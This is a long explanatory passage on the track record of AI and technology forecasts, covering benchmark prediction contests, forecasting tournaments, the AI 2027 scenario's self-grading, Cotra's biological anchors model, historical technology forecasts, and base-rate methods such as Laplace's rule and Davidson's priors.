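The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the forecasters had thought even a score of 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Progress was slower than forecast only on the altered-images benchmark.

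The payouts averaged about $20 per question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt also paid a team with a strong record about $2,500, and the 2022 result on MATH was already near the 75th percentile of that team's forecast for 2026.

The MATH forecast would have been too high instead of too low if the deadline had been one day earlier, on 29 June. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day of the deadline. Steinhardt, in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), puts the previous record at 7%.

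Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, and the results fell close to the middle of what he expected. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave, although Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median of 72.5% looked too low.

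Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself at the top, followed by the AI experts, then the superforecasters from a separate tournament, with Hypermind last. This ranking is weak evidence because he was grading a contest he had entered, and it had only two questions. The separate tournament also had not asked about 2023, so he compared its 2024 forecasts with a newer Metaculus forecast for the same year.

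The contest's criterion was fairly precise. Under the rules in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, a score counted if a published paper or a laboratory's official channel reported it, even if the model was not public, and Steinhardt would settle unclear cases. Readers still disagreed about whether models could use computational tools. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One commenter thought this shouldn't count, because a program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. Another found nothing in the current Metaculus question that ruled it out.

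### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of questions from Metaculus in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He wrote for the funder and noted that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results.

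Metaculus forecasts showed no overall bias because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. They underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain this.

Prieto questions whether all these measures are relevant to AI. One was a ranking of supercomputers, but many of these run scientific simulations and some lack the graphics chips used to train AI. Another was the number of papers published in six months, which may depend mostly on conference deadlines.

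He graded the forecasts with a *log score*, which takes the probability a forecast put near the true answer, divides it by what an even spread over the possible range would have put there, and takes the logarithm. An even spread scores zero, and higher is better. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, while the average for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. About 70% of the AI forecasts beat an even spread. The average may be low because the questions were harder than usual or because forecasters took less care, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

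Forecasts less than a year ahead were about as accurate as those about two years ahead. But many of the questions with longer deadlines were still open, so the analysis gives little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts six years ahead.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In it, 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters* (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) debated 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

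By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
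| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A Brier score computed from the first three rows would be unfair. The "event" in each is presumably AI scoring at least as high as it did, so the grader set the threshold after seeing the result, and the event was certain to have happened. A well-calibrated forecaster would give such events a probability of about 50% on average. Both groups gave much lower probabilities, which means they underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four results aren't independent, because better language models contributed to all of them.

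Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

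Both groups also expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra wrote in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. The experts started with higher figures and lowered them after the debate, so the debate seems to have made their forecasts worse.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. The forecasters were unusually optimistic about the speed of progress. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than the AI Impacts medians.

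| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
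| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Progress on software repairs was slower than forecast. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because earlier checks had suggested that only 5% to 10% were faulty. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, OpenAI later examined the 138 that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. A program that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%, unless it had seen the expected answers in training.

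Many forecasters expected AI labs to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because evidence that a model is good at hacking invites scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what the models could do, and they overestimated the companies' reluctance to report high scores.

The revenue forecast started from too low a baseline. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the later total, which was the high end of the growth many forecasters assumed, would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

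Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For software repairs, 87% of the ranges contained it, so those forecasters were slightly too cautious. For revenue, only 58% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The weapons rating would rise if a model could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create a known one. Many forecasters argued that the first was unlikely, but the second was enough. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed that category from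 its framework.

Some of the close matches in the table may be less exact than they look. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores from the start and end of the year come from different tests. OpenAI itself measured the starting score for FrontierMath, but the final one came from Epoch AI, whose scores are often lower.

The State of AI Report, an annual publication by an investment firm, has a longer record of one-year forecasts. By its own grading, 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The forecasts have no probabilities, and the firm chose what to predict.

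### The expert panel and the year 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts repeatedly. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% for 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has scored 33% on one set of those problems. If that set counts for the forecast question, the prediction was less than half the score already reached. The institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

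The panel also forecast *task horizons* for the end of 2026. The testing organization METR defines a system's task horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. These forecasts aren't due yet. Cotra, who finished third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, made new predictions in January 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that her task-horizon forecast already seemed clearly too low by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. She at first counted that prediction as wrong, then found the case more ambiguous.

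Forecasts of task horizons may be hard to grade. METR wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A forecast based on the old version of METR's test could also look too low because METR changed the tasks. Costa compared seven systems measured on both the old and new versions and found that a doubling on the old version corresponds to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one.

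The panel's best-known forecast is its date for artificial general intelligence. In the institute's April and May 2026 survey, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The definition is demanding because the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates are also conditional on most panelists agreeing that such a system exists before 2100, which has a median probability of 80%.

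With that condition, the implied chance of arrival by 2050 is below 50%. If there is an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is 40%, and it would reach 50% in a later year. This calculation is rough because the medians come from different people's answers, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it is.

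### What "biological anchors" got right and wrong

A forecast can also come from a model of how AI improves. In 2020 Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy that estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, and how quickly developers would get that much. She called her estimates of the requirement *biological anchors*. They included the computation done by a human brain and the total done by all animal brains during evolution. She weighted and combined the anchors.

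The other half of the model has three main parts: how much companies spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and *algorithmic progress*, which is how much less computation better methods need for the same result. Multiplying the three gives the annual growth in "effective" computation.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these assumptions with later estimates by Epoch AI. It finds that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, and so largely foresaw the huge investment in data centres. She expected algorithmic progress to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the later estimate is 3 times. Her model also left out the growing length of training runs, which added computation. Overall, effective computation grew about 10.7 times a year, compared with the 3.6 times she expected.

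Such errors compound. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as the best systems used in 2020, and that effective computation grows at a constant rate. Reaching that level would take about 22 years at 3.6 times a year, until 2042, and under 12 years at 10.7 times a year, until about 2032. If Cotra had changed only the figure for algorithmic progress, from 1.3 to 3, growth would have been 8.3 times a year and the date about 2033. Her actual model was more complicated and gave a median in the early 2050s.

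Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, already well below 3. She then lowered the rate further, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at human-level AI. Measured as compounded growth, roughly two-thirds of her error came from the source and one-third from her adjustment. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

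A critic writing as Nostalgebraist had warned that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two uncertain numbers. He worried mainly about whether hardware would keep getting cheaper, but he also pointed out that the algorithmic estimate had little support.

Astral Codex Ten describes the model's headline date as about twenty years too late, compared with the dates forecasters now find plausible. Those dates could be wrong too, and nobody can know yet because human-level AI has not arrived. The outcomes so far do show that some of the model's inputs were wrong. Alexander, who writes the blog and also graded the survey milestones, is not a neutral grader because he helped write AI 2027.

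### AI 2027, graded by its authors

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence (ability far beyond that of humans) during 2027. The scenario has many dated details but no probabilities, so a grader can only measure how far real events are ahead of or behind its timeline.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted. It estimates that overall progress in 2025 was roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

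A prediction can come true and still score badly if it comes true late. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared, and the scenario's forecast was $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that in October, so by a rough calculation, a rise that should have taken two months took six, about one-third of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

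The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The paper instead averages over categories, which is sensible and gives a lower figure.

They graded task horizons more leniently. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast, though 1.04 may be more useful for judging the model behind it.

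A poor starting estimate affected another grade, as it had with revenue in the survey for 2025. The authors had estimated how much AI tools sped up research software work in early 2025, but later decided the true figure was lower. Comparing the newer, lower estimates with the old starting point made progress look very slow. One of the authors explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts that this revision was the main reason for the 17% score.

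The authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Some were easy, and they admit that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written set of rules, was already true when they published it. Another prediction was wrong. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimate the real lead at no more than two months.

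At 65% of the predicted pace, the progress expected in the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, until late 2027. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved the start of the leap to superintelligence to mid-2028. This assumes that later events will follow in the same order, only more slowly, which nothing guarantees.

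*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the pace to between 70% and 90% in August. In the discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the authors had noted that OpenAI's revenue was now further ahead of the scenario and that its valuation had roughly caught up. As of 2 October, the AI Futures Project had not published a newer grading.

### Why benchmarks beat forecasts

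AI systems outperformed most of the benchmark forecasts made between 2019 and 2022, and in 2025 they far exceeded two of the five median forecasts in the survey. One likely reason is that the questions are about the best score by any system. If ten laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of scoring above 50% on a new test this year, the chance that at least one does is 89%. A forecaster who thinks about what a typical laboratory can do will give a much lower number.

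Adoption works differently, because a system reaches half of all firms only when the typical firm uses it. Rare failures, liability and cost can delay that long after the best laboratory has succeeded, as they did with driverless cars.

Benchmarks are also easy to work on. A laboratory can run the test hundreds of times, see at once whether a change helped, and publish its best result. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench has self-contained tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. When a benchmark attracts less effort or measures something that training does not easily improve, progress can be slower than forecast, as it was with the altered images.

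Forecasters have also been too optimistic about the deployment of technology outside AI. In XPT, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

AI companies' revenue is an important exception, since it grew much faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. Revenue measures what customers paid for the systems, but not how much they gained from them.

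### From one year to thirty

Forecasting next year's benchmark results accurately is weak evidence that someone can predict a date decades away. Suppose one forecaster expects effective computation to triple every year and another expects it to quadruple. After one year their forecasts differ by a third, which is easy to miss when the measurements are poor. If human-level AI needs a trillionfold increase, the first forecaster would expect it in about 25 years and the second in about 20.

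Two people can also agree on every benchmark score and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that general AI is several decades away. A major disagreement between them is how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines that could do every task by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later. Those who expected them later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

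The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, and the correlations were all close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others, so accuracy on these questions was no guide to whose risk estimates were right.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

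## Base rates from other technologies and from the AI record

Researchers have checked well over a thousand dated forecasts about technology in general, from lasers to farm machinery. Most of the deadlines had passed when they checked, so censoring is a much smaller problem than it is for forecasts of human-level AI.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

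That rule is fairly strict. If six experts rated a forecast 2 ("a good prediction") and the other two rated it 4 ("just wrong"), the average would be 2.5 and the forecast would fail, even though three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) lists the best and worst forecasts. The panel gave high marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts to homes, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

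The 80% is a better base rate for a forecast that more firms will use today's language models than for a forecast of human-level AI, although both are about computing. The first is much more like the four best forecasts, which were about cheaper or wider use of things that existed in 1967, such as computers, lasers and satellites.

Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. This could mean that they expected at least 90 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, to which Kahn and Wiener gave roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five". That range allows probabilities as high as 83%, so the original 100 must have been above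 83%. With 45% of the forecasts correct, stating 90% for each gives a Brier score of 0.45, and stating 83% gives 0.39. Both are far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

### Larger samples

The US Defense Department paid for two larger studies by the Tauri Group, a consultancy. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports results from the smaller one, which covered about 300 forecasts. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) describes the other, which Carie Mullins completed in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and managed to check 1,055.

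In both studies, short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and extrapolating numerical trends worked better than relying on opinion. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the reason is not clear from the data.

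The 2012 sample may slightly overstate forecasters' accuracy. Correct forecasts may be easier to check because events that happen usually leave a record, such as a product launch. If so, the half of the assessable forecasts that the team could not check probably includes a larger share of failures.

Mullins later studied forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, including ones about populations and economies, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Mullins marked a forecast about deep-space antennas wrong because the antennas already existed. A forecast was correct if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event occurred between 1997 and 2003.

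| Forecasts | Checked | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |
| 10 years ahead | 47 | 16 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years ahead | 128 | 42 | 33% |
| More than 20 years ahead | 260 | 94 | 36% |

The horizon rows add up to 152 successes out of 435, or 35%, but the subject rows add up to only 147 successes, so the published counts contain a small error.

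Accuracy hardly changes with the forecast horizon, which seems to contradict the earlier studies. The 30% rule partly explains this, because it allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast can be wrong by three years and still count as correct, while a 30-year forecast can be wrong by nine. Under a fixed limit of three years, fewer long forecasts would probably have counted as correct.

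The comparison of methods is also weaker than it looks. Only 10 of the 61 forecasts based on expert opinion were correct, but 60 of the 61 came from a single 1964 report. Of the 80 forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends, 38 were correct, but these came from three documents with success rates of 20%, 43% and 68%, so the choice of document mattered at least as much as the method. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, was also unconvinced by the random guesses that Mullins used as a baseline.

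Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, and Fye and colleagues found the same for technology forecasts. *Futurism’s Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a count, suggests instead that futurists judge feasibility well but are often too optimistic about timing. Both conclusions could be right if people who call themselves futurists are more optimistic than the government agencies and institutes that wrote most of Mullins's documents.

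Samples from other periods and fields give quite different hit rates. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise helped little, and predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than those about the technology itself. An article in War on the Rocks puts the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 70% to 80%, and notes that measures of weapons' performance have grown quite regularly.

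### Ray Kurzweil's marks

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects human-level AI by 2029, has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. According to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, that figure comes from 147 predictions, of which 115 were correct and another 12 were off by only a year or two. Dan Luu, a programmer who writes a technical blog, graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and put their accuracy at 7%.

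Counting the 12 predictions with small timing errors as correct adds only eight percentage points, which explains little of the difference. The two men may have counted different statements, but most of the difference must come from how generously they read them.

Other outside graders gave results between these extremes. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), summarizes two assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Of the predictions about 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Of those about 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and 52% were plainly false.

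Kurzweil's forecasts about lifespan slipped much as Cyc's did. In 2001 he expected that within ten years, medicine would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. The forecast slipped 18 years over a 15-year period, or 1.2 years per year, compared with 1.0 for Cyc. Luu traces the original mistake to generous rounding. Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy each year, when the gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

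### Karnofsky against Luu

Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers. He wanted to know whether thoughtful people could say anything useful about the distant future, and he chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for predicting well. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

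| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Correct, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's poor, and called the overall record "fine". He argued that the writers had put in very little effort, and that careful forecasts of advanced AI should therefore do better. He thinks even a hit rate of about half would be enough to take those forecasts seriously.

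Luu was much harsher. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, he gave Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, and found most of the others too vague to score or uniformly wrong. He thinks they failed because they applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood, and seldom studied their own errors. According to the forum post *Dan Luu Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he also sees their record as evidence against today's attempts to predict the distant future.

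For contrast, Luu looked at people with deep knowledge of one field. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions he made in 2004, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw the importance of the web browser in some detail. But Luu picked these people from memory because he already knew they had done well, so their results can't be used to estimate how often experts succeed.

Much of the disagreement between Karnofsky and Luu is about how strictly to grade predictions. Luu notes that Yegge's score would rise from 50% to between 78% and 89% if Luu gave credit for being roughly right, as people often do for futurists. Karnofsky also wants to know whether people can make interesting predictions that are reasonably likely to be right, and he treats overconfidence as a separate fault, while Luu wants to know which prediction methods to trust.

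Luu's approach is better for a base rate about dates. Most of the science-fiction writers' predictions had no clear deadline, so Arb assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. A correct undated prediction is evidence that the author foresaw a technology, but not that he knew when it would arrive. Among difficult predictions about technological capability with a definite date, the three writers got 11 right and 7 wrong, with 7 ambiguous, which is a good record but a very small sample.

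### Laplace's rule

Human-level AI has no past successes to count, so its base rate has to come from the number of failures. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to do this in the eighteenth century. His rule puts the chance of success on the next trial, after *s* successes in *n* trials, at

> (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

A game with balls shows where the formula comes from. You drop a marker at a random point on a line, then drop *n* balls at random on the same line. A ball is a success if it lands to the left of the marker. The marker's position stands for the unknown chance of success, and at the start every position is equally likely.

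The marker and the *n* balls divide the line into *n* + 2 gaps, counting the ones at the ends. If you know only the order of the objects, the next ball is equally likely to land in any gap. With *s* balls to the left of the marker, *s* + 1 of the gaps are on that side, so the probability that the next ball lands there is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Researchers usually date the start of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting each year since then as a trial gives 70 failures by the end of 2026, although a minority of researchers would say the machine already exists. The chance of success in the next year is then 1/72, or 1.4%.

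The chance of no success over several years is the product of the chances of failure in each year. The probability of another failure is 71/72 in the first year, 72/73 in the second and so on up to 80/81 in the tenth. The product simplifies to 71/81, so the chance of at least one success in ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

Before any trials, the rule gives an oddly high 1/2 chance of success on the first one, so in 1956 it would have given even odds of human-level AI within a year. Counting months instead of years as trials makes this worse, raising the chance to 12/13, or 92%. After 70 years the choice of unit hardly matters, since the chance for the next decade is 12.5% with months and 12.3% with years, but both figures still depend on the assumed 1/2 chance on the first trial.

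It also treats success as equally likely in 1960 and 2026, although the field now has far more researchers and computing power. It ignores all the abilities AI systems have gained between those years.

### Tom Davidson's starting assumptions

In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson kept the basic idea but replaced the unrealistic starting point. He defined the target as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked how likely a field trying to build such programs is to succeed in its first year.

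To answer, he looked at other ambitious goals, including technologies that a scientific field had set out to develop and well-known mathematical conjectures. He favoured a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year, within a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the starting chance is 1/*N*, the probability of success in the next *m* years after *n* failures becomes

> *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. The table applies other values to the ten years after 2026.

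| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 10/81 = 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 10/179 = 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 10/379 = 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10/1,079 = 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure should lower the estimate a lot for someone who started at 1 in 2, but only slightly for someone who started at 1 in 300, because that person expected a long wait anyway.

Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase, either in the field's accumulated research or in the most computing power anyone had used to develop a system. If a trial is a 1% increase in computing power, a year in which the largest amount used grows by 40% contains about 34 trials, and a year in which it quadruples contains about 139. Recent years then offer several times as many chances to succeed as the 1970s did.

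His central estimates for human-level AI by 2036, assuming none by 2020, were about 4% based on calendar years, 8% based on research and 15% based on computing power. After weighing these and other variations, he settled on about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. Six years later, the calendar version gives 2.6% for the same date.

Davidson deliberately left out most of what people know about AI, such as what current systems can do and how researchers think they could improve them. The 8% is a starting point for someone who then weighs that evidence, so it would be a mistake to quote it as his forecast.

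### How often AI projects kept their own dates

Laplace's rule also works for projects. The table lists the symbolic and cognitive-architecture projects described earlier whose leaders set a date that has passed. It excludes forecasts about computers in general, such as Simon's four forecasts.

| Project | Date | Promise | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI project | 1973 | A fully intelligent machine | No |
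| XCON | September 1979 | A program that configures 75% of orders correctly | Yes |
| Fifth Generation | About 1991 | Computers that converse, translate and reason | No |
| Strategic Computing | Early 1990s | A self-driving vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval battle system | No |
| Cyc | 1993 to 2011 | Learning by reading, then use on every computer | No |
| Novamente and OpenCog | 2016 | A "positive Singularity", if people really tried | No |

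XCON was the only success among the six projects, so the rule gives the next project a (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%, chance of success, with a 95% probability that the true rate is below 52%. If XCON had also failed, the estimate would be half as high, at 1/8, and the upper bound would be 35%.

Most of these promises were about capability rather than deployment. Only XCON and Cyc had a date for giving a system to outside users, and XCON's was for delivery, with regular use starting about three months later. With one success out of two, the rule gives an estimate of 1/2, the same as it gives with no evidence. These promises therefore give a useful base rate for dated promises of a working system, but not for deployment dates in the strict sense.

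Counting statements instead of projects lowers the estimate. Cyc has six clear misses, and Strategic Computing has three, one for each application. With one statement from each of the other four projects, that makes one success in 13, so the rule gives 2/15, or 13%, with an upper bound of 30%. The count by project is more reliable, even though the larger sample looks more precise, because Cyc's misses aren't independent. Two of them are forecasts of the same event, made a year apart.

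Several entries are also doubtful. The Stanford date comes from what Moravec wrote 25 years after the project began, and the OpenCog date depended on a condition that nobody can check. Without those two, the record is one in four, and the estimate rises to 33%.

The largest problem is missing projects. These six are famous, XCON because it succeeded and Cyc because it failed. Soar and ACT-R are excluded because their builders named no dates, although both led to systems that outsiders used. DuPont's many small expert systems are also missing. Their developers presumably had deadlines, but few people publish deadlines for modest programs. If four such projects had set dates and met them, the record would be five in ten and the estimate 50%.

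### Choosing the reference class

A wider or narrower set of past cases can change the answer several times over. The estimates below use Laplace's rule.

| Reference class | Promises or forecasts that succeeded | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' predictions about self-driving cars, collected by Brooks | 0 of 18 | 5% |
| The four projects above that aimed at general intelligence | 0 of 4 | 17% |
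| All six projects | 1 of 6 | 25% |
| Long-range technology forecasts in Mullins's study | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations | About 45 of 100 | 45% |
| One-year forecasts by the State of AI Report | 33 of 69 | 48% |

Part of the range across the rows comes from differences in what was graded and who graded it. Mullins, for example, counted a forecast as a failure if the event came much too early, while the State of AI Report graded its own forecasts. Its record also varies from year to year, and only two of its ten forecasts for 2025 came fully true.

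Forecasters have to choose a row by judging which differences matter, because no calculation can pick the right one. It helps to compare the size of the promise, the time allowed and who wanted the result. A team with a customer, a narrow task and nine months resembles XCON's developers, while one that promises a general mind in ten years belongs with the four failures, even if its technology is entirely different. Without these details, a forecaster might start at 25% and treat anything from 5% to 50% as reasonable.

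The base rate also has to count the same kind of event as the prediction. Even 25% would be too high for the criterion about Soar in logistics, which requires large net savings at five companies, because XCON, the only success among the six projects, served one company.

### Adding present evidence

A base rate describes a project before anyone looks at it closely. Bayes' rule shows how far a new fact should move the estimate:

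> odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the project will succeed ÷ chance of the evidence if it will fail)

A project with a 25% chance of meeting its date has odds of 1 to 3. Suppose that, a year before the deadline, 60% of projects that will meet their dates have an outside firm paying for a pilot, but only 15% of those that will miss them do (both figures are invented). A paid pilot is then four times as likely if the project will succeed, so seeing one raises the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. Without one, the ratio is 40% to 85% and the probability falls to 14%.

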